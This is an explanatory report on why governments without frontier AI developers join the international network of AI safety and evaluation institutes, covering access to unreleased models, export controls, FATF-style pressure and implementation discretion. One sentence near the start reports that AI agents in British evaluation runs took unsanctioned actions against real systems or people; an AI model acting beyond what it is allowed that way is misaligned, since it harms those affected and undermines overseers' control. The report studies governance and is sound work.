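# Why states without frontier AI developers join international AI safety standard-setting networks

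## The AI safety institute network and the states without frontier developers

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) is a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union that develop common methods for testing advanced artificial intelligence. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. The United States is the only member that is indisputably home to companies building the most capable AI models. China, home to most of the other leading companies, is not a member. The Network's other nine members therefore spend public money and scarce expertise agreeing on how to test products made mostly by foreign companies. Many of these governments have also called for a stronger international body to set safety standards for such products.

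### Frontier models and the bodies that test them

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. That level rises as models improve, so lawmakers who need a fixed threshold tend to use the amount of training computation as a rough proxy for capability. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 transparency law, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

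An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The British and American governments announced the first two in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, because they wanted the technical capacity to evaluate cutting-edge models themselves, according to *Time*. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, divides an institute's work into research, testing and guidance. Staff obtain access to a model, sometimes before its release, and try to find out what it can do in areas such as hacking or biological weapons. They also try to break its safeguards, and they report what they learn to the developer and their own government. The tests themselves can go wrong. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*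 (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the British institute recorded nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

Apart from the European Commission's AI Office, the institutes have little formal power. The British institute cannot compel companies to hand over models and depends on their goodwill, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The AI Office enforces the AI Act and also represents the EU in the Network. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, found the Office so different from the others that its 2024 survey, *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, said it was not an AI safety institute. Budgets also varied widely that year: about £100 million for the British institute, 50 million Canadian dollars over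 five years for Canada's, and 10 million US dollars for one year of the American one.

### Standards, treaties and laws

A law binds people and companies inside a jurisdiction, and a regulator or court can enforce it. A treaty, such as the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, binds the states that ratify it, and they usually have to pass their own laws to carry it out. A standard is an agreed technical or regulatory norm, such as a definition, a test procedure or a threshold. It isn't binding on its own, but it gains force when a law refers to it, a buyer writes it into a contract, or customers expect companies to follow it.

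A standard can become part of law in only a few steps. The AI Act left the detailed duties of frontier developers to codes of practice, and CSIS suggested in 2024 that the AI Office might draw on the Network's work when writing them. Two governments can also share a standard while their laws differ, just as two countries can measure speed in the same units but set different limits.

A standard-setting body is an organisation that agrees on norms, which states or firms then choose, or come under pressure, to adopt. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which has formal drafting and voting procedures, is a familiar example. The Network is a looser one. Its members publish best practices for people who evaluate AI models, and anyone may follow or ignore them.

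### Which states count as non-frontier

A non-frontier state is one that hosts no developer of frontier models. Schwab and colleagues count a jurisdiction as non-frontier if, according to published outside estimates, no developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model at or above California's threshold by 30 July 2026. They chose headquarters because they were interested in governments' control over developers. A non-frontier government has to deal with models from companies that it can neither license nor tax.

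France, Canada and South Korea are boundary cases. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general-purpose models, but the estimated computation used to train them falls below the frontier threshold. Naver and LG train their own large models in South Korea, but neither company has produced one that ranks with the best American or Chinese models, so the country counts as non-frontier for now. A single very large training run could change the classification of any of the three countries.

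The United Kingdom is harder to classify. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, so Britain is a frontier state on a literal reading of the test. But DeepMind belongs to an American company, and an October 2026 report in The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, described Britain as a country without any major AI developer. Events that autumn favour the second description, because Britain has the laboratory and many of the researchers but does not have the final say on who sees the models. In September, the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. When the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced in October that the institute was testing the latest models,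 including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, he spoke of being "reliant on someone else's technology".

How one classifies these countries affects the argument about motives. A government that hosts a company like Mistral or DeepMind may join an international body to protect its AI industry, or the chance of developing one, and its reasons may not apply to a country without a comparable company. Australia, Japan, Kenya and Singapore are clearer examples of states without frontier developers, and Korea is nearly as clear.

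### From the Seoul statement to the Seoul guidance

The Network grew out of a summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024, the leaders of Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). They committed to very little, saying only that their cooperation "may include" steps such as sharing information about models and building tests together.

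The membership that emerged was slightly different. In September 2024 the US secretaries of commerce and state, Gina Raimondo and Antony Blinken, announced that Kenya would complete the initial group, and Germany and Italy were not in it. The members met for the first time that November in San Francisco, with the United States as inaugural chair. In the mission statement they adopted there, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities:

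- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, with members sharing the most relevant results;
- testing, including common best practices and joint exercises;
- guidance, meaning shared approaches to matters such as how to interpret test results;
- inclusion, by which the members meant sharing information and tools with countries at every level of development.

Every one of the four carries the qualifier "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

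Over the following year, the American and British institutes and the Network itself all dropped "safety" from their names. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026), and the British one became the AI Security Institute. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The new name reflected a focus on the science of measurement and evaluation, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, and the UK became Network Coordinator. The change narrowed the mandate on paper, because measuring what a model can do is a smaller task than making it safe, and a government that does not want to regulate can still support measurement.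 The US remained involved, and its National Institute of Standards and Technology published the members' agreed principles in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

After the San Diego meeting, Britain's AI Security Institute published a post titled *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The post lists points on which members agreed, such as that evaluators should state their objectives and report uncertainty, and questions still open, such as how much an evaluator should disclose. The institute promised fuller documentation later in 2026. This came in July, when members met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference and completed their first best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators.

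*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026), the account of that July meeting, lists the same ten members as at the launch. Membership appears to have stayed the same through the autumn of 2026. The most likely newcomer is Germany, which announced its own institute on 31 August and intends it to join the Network (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, 2026).

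| Member | Institute or office | Frontier developer at home |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | None at the launch; the government announced one in November 2025 | No |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Boundary case (Cohere) |
| European Union | AI Office of the European Commission | Boundary case (Mistral) |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), new since the launch | Boundary case (Mistral) |
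| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | No |
| Kenya | None when it joined | No |
| South Korea | Korean AI Safety Institute | No |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | No |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Boundary case (Google DeepMind) |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Yes |

Countries never strictly needed an institute to join. The mission statement is written on behalf of "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices", and in the autumn of 2024 France, Australia and Kenya all lacked an institute. Kenya sent its Special Envoy for Technology, Philip Thigo, to San Francisco, and *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*, a report by the state broadcaster KBC, described the country as the first and only African member. It is unclear whether Kenya has since founded an institute.

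### Joining, signing and adopting

Joining a body, signing a text and adopting a standard look alike in press releases but differ a good deal in how much they require of a government. Joining means taking a seat and sending people to meetings. Signing means putting the government's name to the text. Adopting means writing the standard into domestic rules, which changes what companies or officials have to do.

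States readily sign international statements on AI, but signing the ones described here did not make them members of any body. At Bletchley, 28 governments and the EU signed a declaration. At Seoul six months later, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' texts, and 27 countries and the EU signed a further text the next day. On 21 September 2026, Singapore, the EU and 19 other countries called on the members of the United Nations to explore creating an international institution that would set standards for frontier AI and make verification possible. Neither the United States nor China was among them, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* noted.

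Signing at Seoul did not amount to joining the Network either. Germany and Italy signed but were not founding members, while Kenya became a founding member without having signed. Signing and joining are the same act only when the text is an organisation's founding agreement. This was the case for the 29 countries that became founding members of a new Shanghai-based body in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Some commentators confuse signing with having an institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that ten other countries had set up organisations like the British institute, but they linked to the UK government's press release on the Seoul agreement. The ten countries in that release are the signatories, including Britain, and several of them had no institute at the time.

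Adoption is the rarest of the three. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas examined (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting). But only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and they found no jurisdiction outside the EU that legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The Network members in the sample, other than the EU, therefore discuss how to evaluate models but do not legally require developers to do so. Existing binding duties tend to fall on others, such as firms that deploy or buy AI systems.

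States outside the Network also make rules. Kenya and Nigeria are both drafting some of the most demanding obligations in that sample, though Nigeria has no seat, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. Membership and regulation are therefore poor evidence of each other, and they need not have the same explanation.

### Why membership is a puzzle

Before the Network's first meeting, CSIS warned that collaboration would demand staff time, capacity and possibly money, and that the Network would compete with the G7, the UN, the OECD, ISO and others for the same few officials who understand the subject. Some members did commit money at the launch. According to NIST's fact sheet on the first meeting (2024), Korea committed 7.2 million US dollars over four years to research on the risks of AI-generated content, and Australia 2.2 million Australian dollars a year.

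The benefits of membership for states without frontier developers are less obvious. The United States was the Network's first chair, and the United Kingdom now coordinates it. The think tank argued to American readers that the Network was worthwhile partly because it would extend US leadership over practices that would mostly affect US companies. Kenyan and Australian delegates help refine tests for models that neither government can order developers to change. The Network's guidance is public, so a state could apply as much of it as it liked without joining or paying for travel.

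The light demands of membership partly explain why these states join. The commitments are non-binding, a few officials attend a few meetings a year, and governments often join bodies on those terms. A seat at a technical workshop therefore may not reflect a deep strategy. But easy membership does not explain what a government with a handful of AI specialists hopes to get by sending them to this body instead of another. Nor would it explain why states would join a future body whose members had to accept inspections or enforce common rules.

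There are five competing explanations for why states without frontier developers join the Network. According to the access account, they join to obtain information, tools and contacts that outsiders do not get, or to avoid being shut out once others have formed the group. A second account is based on implementation discretion: members give up little autonomy because they can choose which parts of a standard to apply, when and how strictly. On the learning account, officials gain skill in testing AI faster than their own country could develop it alone. On the status account, states join to be recognized as serious countries in AI, regardless of what the meetings produce. On the influence account, they hope to shape standards that are still unsettled, even from a weak position.

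## Access and the cost of being left out

A government can have good reason to join a body it wishes nobody had founded. The access account is strongest in this form, because it requires only that Kenya or South Korea would do worse outside the Network than inside it, now that other countries have formed it. This can be true even if neither country is better off than it was before the Network existed.

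### Gruber's argument

The political scientist Lloyd Gruber argued in *Ruling the World* (2000) that some members of voluntary organisations end up worse off than they were under the old status quo, so the fact that states join a body freely doesn't show that all of them gain from it. The losing members stay because those who benefit could continue without them, an ability Gruber called "go-it-alone power". Once the powerful states have gone ahead, the old status quo is no longer available.

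Some invented numbers show how this works for a state that did not found the body and for the states that did.

| Situation | Value to the state | Value to the founders |
|---|---|---|
| The body does not exist | 10 | 10 |
| The body exists and the state stays outside | 4 | 13 |
| The body exists and the state joins | 6 | 15 |

The state would like to keep its original 10 points, but once the founders have formed the body, it can only choose between 4 points outside and 6 inside. It joins and ends up 4 points below where it started. Its exclusion cost, the loss from staying outside after the body exists, is 2 points. Nobody has threatened the state, and its decision to join would look voluntary to an observer at the signing ceremony.

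The argument also depends on the founders' payoffs. They gain 3 by going ahead without the state, so it cannot stop them by refusing to join. If a body without the state were worth only 8 to them, they would not form it, and the state could keep its 10 by refusing. The founders gain only 2 from including the state, which limits what they would concede to get it to join. A country whose participation adds little to a body has little bargaining power, and most states without frontier developers are in roughly this position.

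Gruber's main cases were European monetary unification and the North American Free Trade Agreement. The United States and Canada signed a trade agreement in 1988, and Mexico asked for its own in 1990. Gruber argues that Mexico's leaders were responding to Canadian firms' privileged access to the American market, which Mexico could not have undone by staying out.

If the state had valued the world without the body at 3 instead of 10, it would still have chosen membership at 6 over exclusion at 4, but it would have gained from the body's creation. Its decision to join is therefore evidence only that it preferred membership to exclusion. Showing that Gruber's mechanism was at work also requires evidence of what the government wanted before the body existed. Richard Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, a review of Gruber's book, credited him with new insight into why states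 join institutions but disagreed with his explanation of why institutions have multiplied.

The founders of the Network did have go-it-alone power. The American and British institutes signed their own partnership in April 2024, seven months before the Network first met, and could have continued as a pair. It is much harder to argue that the Network's creation left other governments worse off, because a government that had no early access to frontier models in 2023 did not lose access when the ten members began meeting. The argument should therefore rest on the smaller claim that members get something useful that outsiders do not.

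### What a club can withhold

Economists distinguish public goods from club goods. Many people can use a public good, such as a lighthouse, at once, and nobody can keep others from using it. Many people can also use a club good at once until it becomes crowded, but its provider can turn people away. The usual examples are a private swimming pool and a subscription television channel.

Whether a state loses anything by being left out depends on this distinction. Suppose a body produces only published guidance, worth 2 to a state that had 10 before, and membership costs 1 in travel and staff time. A member ends up with 11 and an outsider with 12, because the outsider can read the guidance without joining. The access account explains why states join only if the body also produces club goods worth more than the cost of membership.

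Thurnherr's (2025) *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* bears on how much of an AI safety institute's knowledge could become a club good for the Network. She went through each category of the British and American institutes' information, considering whether it might contain a company's secrets and whether a leak could help someone build or misuse dangerous capabilities.

She recommended that the two institutes share evaluation and risk-management standards, definitions of an AI incident, and lessons about running an institute with the whole Network by default, along with testing software such as the British institute's Inspect platform. She would decide case by case on unfinished research, forecasts of what models will be able to do, test results that an institute shares only after a model's release, and detailed test methods, which may include ways of drawing out a model's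 dangerous abilities.

By default, she would not share early access to models, test results before release, detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, or models' numerical weights with the Network. Trusted allies might still share some of this privately. She was concerned partly about leaks to rival states and criminals, and partly about losing the companies' trust, which institutes without legal powers depend on. If a company saw its secrets circulating among ten governments, it could stop cooperating with the government it first gave them to.

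The information that is safest to share with the Network is also the information institutes have least reason to keep from non-members. Inspect is open-source software, and the Network has published its guidance on evaluations, so non-members miss little in that category except the chance to ask questions. The information outsiders most want is mostly too sensitive to share with the Network as well. That leaves the case-by-case material as the most likely club good. However, Thurnherr was making a proposal, and it is unclear how much of this material members actually exchange.

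### Blacklists and the banks that enforce them

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows how much a state can lose by staying outside an informal standards regime. The G7 founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing. It has about forty members and no treaty. Its forty Recommendations are not legally binding, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to them, most through regional bodies modelled on the FATF rather than as members of the FATF itself.

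Assessors from other countries first examine a jurisdiction's laws and how well they work in practice, and publish the results. A country with poor results normally has a year to improve. If it does not improve enough, the FATF can place it on the "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring and agree on an action plan with its government. The FATF puts countries with the most serious failings on the "black list" and calls on all governments to apply stricter checks or countermeasures to them. It updates both lists three times a year, and assessors visit a grey-listed country to confirm its reforms before the FATF removes it from the list.

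Banks do most of the enforcing. A bank in a small country usually needs a larger bank abroad, called a correspondent, to handle payments in dollars or euros. Regulators can fine the correspondent heavily if dirty money passes through its accounts. From a listing, the correspondent learns for free that money from a particular country carries more risk. It then has to check transactions more closely, and for a small account the checks may cost more than the fees bring in. It can raise its prices, delay payments or close the account. Each bank does this to protect itself, without anyone organising a boycott.

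The losses can be large even for countries on the milder grey list. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP.

Julia Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, tested whether this pressure changes laws. She studied the listing process that the FATF began using in 2010, under which a country became eligible for review if it failed at least ten of the sixteen most important Recommendations. The outcome was whether, and how soon, a country criminalized terrorist financing in the way the FATF required. Morse used a survival model, which compares the countries that have not yet changed their law at each point in time and estimates whether the listed ones are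 more likely to change theirs next.

Listed countries were significantly more likely to pass the law. Morse also found that international banks moved resources away from them, which supports her explanation that markets enforced the rules. However, the comparison is not an experiment. The FATF prioritized countries with larger financial sectors, where losing foreign banking would hurt most, so listing might have had less effect elsewhere. The study also measured whether governments passed a law, which they can do without prosecuting anyone.

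J. C. Sharman (2008), in *Power and Discourse in Policy Diffusion*, had already asked why so many developing states adopted anti-money-laundering rules that were expensive and had little evidence of reducing crime. From interviews with officials and his own observation of meetings, he concluded that governments adopted the rules for reasons other than having studied them and found that they worked. Some acted under direct coercion, above all from the FATF's earlier blacklist, which named 23 jurisdictions in 2000 and 2001. Others were competing for foreign investment and did not want to look riskier than their neighbours. A third group copied the rules because respectable states had them, a motive closer to the status account.

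Both studies support Gruber's general point that small states accepted burdensome rules they had hardly any part in writing because going without them had become worse. But Morse and Sharman explain why states adopt rules, while the puzzle about the Network is why states join. The FATF lists countries for what their laws and authorities do, whether or not they are members. Turkey and South Africa were both members when they went on the grey list. A country that wanted to escape the banks' attention had to change its rules, and joining the FATF would not have been enough.

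### Who gets models before release

Early access to a frontier model would be a valuable club good. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic first previewed in April 2026, is an example. The model is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and Anthropic restricted it to a selected group, mainly American companies, that used it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers could exploit them. Governments and banks without access had to wait while this group made its repairs. According to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană cere acces la Inteligenţa Artificială avansată*, a Romanian report from May, several American banks already had access, and the president of Germany's central bank, Joachim Nagel, wanted all institutions to have it so that they could compete on equal terms.

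Access of this kind comes from agreements between a company and a single government. In 2024 the American institute signed the first such agreements announced by the US government, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements let it receive major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Under its new name, CAISI, the institute later added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The British institute has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), and it tested Mythos before the April preview.

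Australia signed a memorandum with Anthropic in April 2026, under which the company will share findings about new capabilities and risks and take part in joint evaluations with the Australian institute. Anthropic compared this to its arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes, which it said had included early access.

| Government | What it obtained | How |
|---|---|---|
| United States | New models from five companies before release | Agreements with each company, from 2024 |
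| United Kingdom | Several models before release, including Mythos and GPT-6 Astra | Voluntary agreements with companies |
| Japan | Early access to Anthropic models | Arrangement between Anthropic and Japan's institute |
| Australia | Findings on new models and joint evaluations | Memorandum with Anthropic, April 2026 |
| European Union | OpenAI models, then Mythos 5 in September 2026 | The Commission's negotiations with each company |

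The European Union's seat in the Network did little to help it get access to frontier models. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the EU GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work. By then, Anthropic and the European Commission had met four or five times about Mythos without reaching a conclusion. Anthropic proposed access late that month, but the two sides still had to settle the terms. One issue was how far the company could see into European systems while officials used the model, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*.

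The EU's access also needed American approval, and the US government at first opposed giving Mythos to foreign governments in order to preserve its technological lead, according to StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*, citing CNBC. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere, access to Mythos or its sister model Fable, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company responded by shutting off both models for everyone, Fortune (2026) reported. The European Commission objected that such controls should not discriminate, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).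 Washington lifted the controls about three weeks after imposing them.

By 10 September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 but did not have the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The EU got this access after months of bargaining directly with Anthropic, with the US government indirectly involved. ENISA has no seat in the Network, where the Commission's AI Office represents the EU.

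Even Britain, with the best access of any government outside the United States, could lose it at short notice. Its AI Security Institute did not receive Mythos 5.1. No organisation outside the United States had the model, according to a letter from the institute's director reported by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. In September, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models. The official reason, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, was that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. A senior official told Politico that this applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

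The administration soon reversed its request, The Business Times reported in *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, citing an 11 October report in the Telegraph. Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied for the change and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked how durable the arrangement was, he said one had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. These accounts describe Britain recovering its access through ministers, executives and a royal summit, and do not mention the Network, which Britain coordinates.

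### How much does an outsider lose?

The access account faces a serious objection. Mediafax reported that in early June 2026, the British government was the only entity outside the United States known to have obtained Mythos. As far as anyone knew, the Network's eight other members outside the United States had no more access to it than countries that had never joined. The June export order did not distinguish between members and non-members, and neither did Anthropic when it kept Mythos 5.1 inside the United States.

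France and Germany offer a rough test of whether a national seat brings early access. France has had its own seat since the Network began, while Germany has had only the EU's, but there is no sign that France obtained Mythos sooner than Germany.

The access account could still hold if members benefit indirectly. A Korean or Kenyan evaluator may never test an unreleased model but can meet people who have. From them, the evaluator can learn what went wrong in a British test or whom to call during an incident, which the published guidance does not cover. Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said after her country's tests of Mythos that many governments were extremely interested in learning from the institute's work. This indirect benefit is plausible, and it is probably the best description of what the Network itself can withhold. But Britain can also talk to non-members. Kendall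 was speaking about cooperation with France, Canada and Germany, and Germany was not a member.

Membership could also help a country win agreements of its own. All four countries whose institutes Anthropic named in its announcement about Australia belong to the Network, and a company might prefer to deal with an institute whose staff already know the common methods. Yet the three besides the United States are also wealthy American allies with technical expertise and important markets, which would make them attractive partners anyway. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* reports that when Germany decided to set up an institute, the industry association Bitkom argued that it would need top technical talent to deal with companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI on equal terms. A government can build that expertise whether or not it belongs to the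 Network. Kenya would be a more informative case, because wealth and market size would be poor explanations if it obtained early access after several years in the Network.

Another problem with the FATF comparison is that AI has no counterpart to the correspondent bank. A bank can learn something from a FATF listing about the risk of doing business with customers in the listed country. The Network does not rate governments, so an AI company or cloud provider can learn almost nothing about a country's customers from its absence. The FATF also puts pressure on the countries whose banks handle the suspicious money, whereas the developers that the Network's standards concern are mostly in the United States. Cutting off a country that has no frontier developer would therefore do little to make frontier models safer.

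A future body could apply stronger pressure by making access to its members' markets conditional on compliance. Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with the supply chain for AI chips, deals in goods that its members could more easily withhold. The Network has no such means of applying pressure today, although the US government showed in June that it can cut off foreign users on its own.

The rest of the access account depends largely on what membership might be worth later. Suppose that a seat takes 1 unit of a government's staff time a year and brings it nothing yet. If there is a 10 percent chance that the Network will soon control something worth 20 and refuse latecomers, the seat has an expected value of 2, and the government should take it. Officials who saw Washington restrict foreign access to frontier models and then relent, twice between June and October, have some reason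 to think this way. But the same reasoning would justify joining almost any organisation that requires little staff time, and it depends on the Network refusing latecomers. Germany intends to join about two years after the first meeting. If the members admit it on ordinary terms, it will have lost little by waiting.

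## Freedom in how to implement standards

The Network has so far left its members almost entirely free to make their own rules. No member has to change a law, admit inspectors or report on what it has done with the group's advice. According to the discretion account, this is why states join. A government can take part before deciding how to regulate AI, and it will not have broken a promise if it later chooses light rules or none.

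Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, made a similar point in November 2026, when France gathered governments and AI companies to support a joint call on AI security. She argued for closer exchanges on assessing risks but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews (2026). The French communiqué contained no timetable or sanctions. Her remarks are evidence that at least one member of the Network values this freedom, but they do not show that Japan joined because of it.

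### How much an agreement asks of a state

The same agreement can require a lot of one state and nothing of another, depending on what each would have done anyway. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) uses this idea to define the "depth" of an agreement. In theory, depth is the extent to which an agreement captures the benefits of perfect cooperation. Because those benefits are hard to calculate, the paper proposes measuring how far the agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. An agreement to cut tariffs from 60 percent to 20 percent is deep if the tariffs would otherwise have stayed at 60, but it has no depth for a country whose government had already planned to cut them to 20.

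A hypothetical example shows how depth affects the decision to join. Suppose a government's AI rules have a strictness of 2, and a standard requires 6. Membership brings the government a benefit of 3, and each one-point increase in strictness subtracts 1 from that benefit. Meeting the standard would take a four-point increase and leave the government 1 worse off, so it stays out. If members may fall short of the standard by 2, a two-point increase is enough, and the government joins because it gains 1.

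The table adds a stricter state and a more lenient one, with the same costs and benefits.

| Strictness at the start | Members must reach 6 | Members may fall short by 2 | Members may fall short by any amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Joins and rises to 6 | Joins and stays at 5 | Joins and stays at 5 |
| 2 | Stays out at 2 | Joins and rises to 4 | Joins and stays at 2 |
| 0 | Stays out at 0 | Stays out at 0 | Joins and stays at 0 |
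| Total strictness | 8 | 9 | 7 |

A little leeway increases the total because the state that started at 2 tightens its rules by two steps, while the strictest state avoids only one step of tightening. With unlimited leeway, every state joins and none changes its rules.

States join for the 3 units that membership is worth, however much leeway they have, and leeway only makes membership less burdensome. A state that stays out keeps complete freedom over its rules and doesn't have to send anyone to meetings. Discretion therefore can't explain membership by itself, and governments must want something else from the Network.

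Depth also matters for judging whether an agreement works. Some scholars had noticed that states usually keep their agreements without much threat of punishment, and had concluded that enforcement was not very important. Downs and his co-authors compared them to a school board member who attends concerts after her district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent. She hears no more wrong notes than in a neighbouring district without cuts, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose what to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to break.

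The three researchers illustrated the argument with a model of two countries that both charge tariffs of 100 percent. Each would gain if both cut their tariffs, but would gain even more by cheating while the other complied. Either can punish cheating by temporarily returning to high tariffs. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 percent cut. Even the threat of permanent punishment can sustain a cut of only about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the agreement as the cuts deepen.

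They found the same pattern in real agreements. They considered the Montreal Protocol of 1987 shallow because most of the early cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified it. As trade agreements became deeper, governments strengthened enforcement. Under the old trade rules, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. Since the creation of the World Trade Organization (WTO), rulings take effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them.

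If all ten members of the Network follow its guidance without enforcement, that will be weak evidence that they are willing to accept a demanding standard.

### Four kinds of discretion

A state can have several kinds of freedom over a standard, and a body can allow some of them without allowing the others.

- Whether to adopt it. Some treaties let their members vote on technical rules that then bind everyone, but often with a right for individual states to opt out, as Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, describe.
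- Which parts to adopt. Many countries outside the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, have adopted some of its rules and left out others.
- When to apply it. A government can accept a standard immediately but give companies five years to meet it.
- How strictly to enforce it. A regulator can employ three inspectors or three hundred, and its fines can be ruinous or trivial.

Outsiders can check most of these choices by reading a country's laws. Lax enforcement is harder to detect, because outsiders would need to know which companies the regulator inspected, what it found and what it decided to overlook. A government under strong pressure to adopt a standard but unwilling to accept its effects can therefore pass the whole standard into law and enforce it weakly. If a future body certified countries' regulatory systems, it would have to check for weak enforcement, and its members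 would have much less discretion than the Network's members have now.

### Mock compliance after the Asian financial crisis

Several Asian governments used their discretion over enforcement in this way after the 1997–98 financial crisis. The international financial community blamed the crisis on poor financial governance in the affected countries. The G7 asked specialised bodies to set standards of good practice, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank promoted them worldwide. *Governing finance* (Walter, 2008) examines how four countries responded to intense pressure to adopt these standards.

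According to the book's table of contents, he looked at banking supervision in Indonesia, corporate governance in Thailand, both topics in Malaysia and South Korea, and financial disclosure in South Korea. He found varying degrees of what he called "mock" compliance, in which governments formally adopted standards without the changes in behaviour that the standards were supposed to bring.

For example, suppose a standard requires banks to report a loan as bad when the borrower is 90 days late, and the government puts this rule into law. On day 89, a bank gives the borrower a new loan to pay off the old one. The supervisor knows this and does not object. The law matches the standard, and the bank's accounts look healthy.

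Walter found that real compliance would have been very expensive for companies and politically difficult for governments. The crisis was so deep that many businesses could not easily afford stricter rules. Families also controlled many firms, and corporate governance standards that give outside shareholders more say threaten that control. He concluded that international standards have limited effects when domestic politicians, institutions and companies do not support them.

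A country without a frontier developer faces different pressures over AI standards. The resistance in East Asia came largely from powerful domestic companies. A standard for frontier models would impose most of its costs on companies in the United States and China, so Kenya or Australia would have few local developers asking the regulator not to enforce it. In the terms of the worked example, each step towards strictness might cost such a government less than 1.

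These governments could still want some leeway in how they implement standards. They would need specialists to enforce a standard, and a foreign company might delay releasing a product in a small market with strict rules. Standards can also place duties on local businesses that use AI systems. But borderline cases such as France, Canada and South Korea would probably want the most leeway, because their own developers might one day have to meet frontier standards.

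The four Asian governments were also under outside pressure when they badly needed the confidence of lenders and investors. The Network's members face no comparable pressure, and they do not need to pretend to comply with guidance they are free to ignore.

### What the Network's 2026 documents ask for

The consensus that members published in February 2026 has eight points, all addressed to evaluators. Evaluators should state their objectives and uncertainties, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the tests, and check the quality of their work even when money is short. They should decide whether they are measuring a model at its best or as people will ordinarily use it. They should report each evaluation separately and explain the main findings in language that non-specialists can follow. They should also consider different languages and cultures, because a model's safeguards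 may work in one language and fail in another.

None of these points requires a government to do anything. NIST called the consensus "preliminary" and linked American participation to its work on voluntary standards. Members agreed on how to conduct a good measurement but left other questions open, including whether evaluations should use a "risk model", an explanation of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm.

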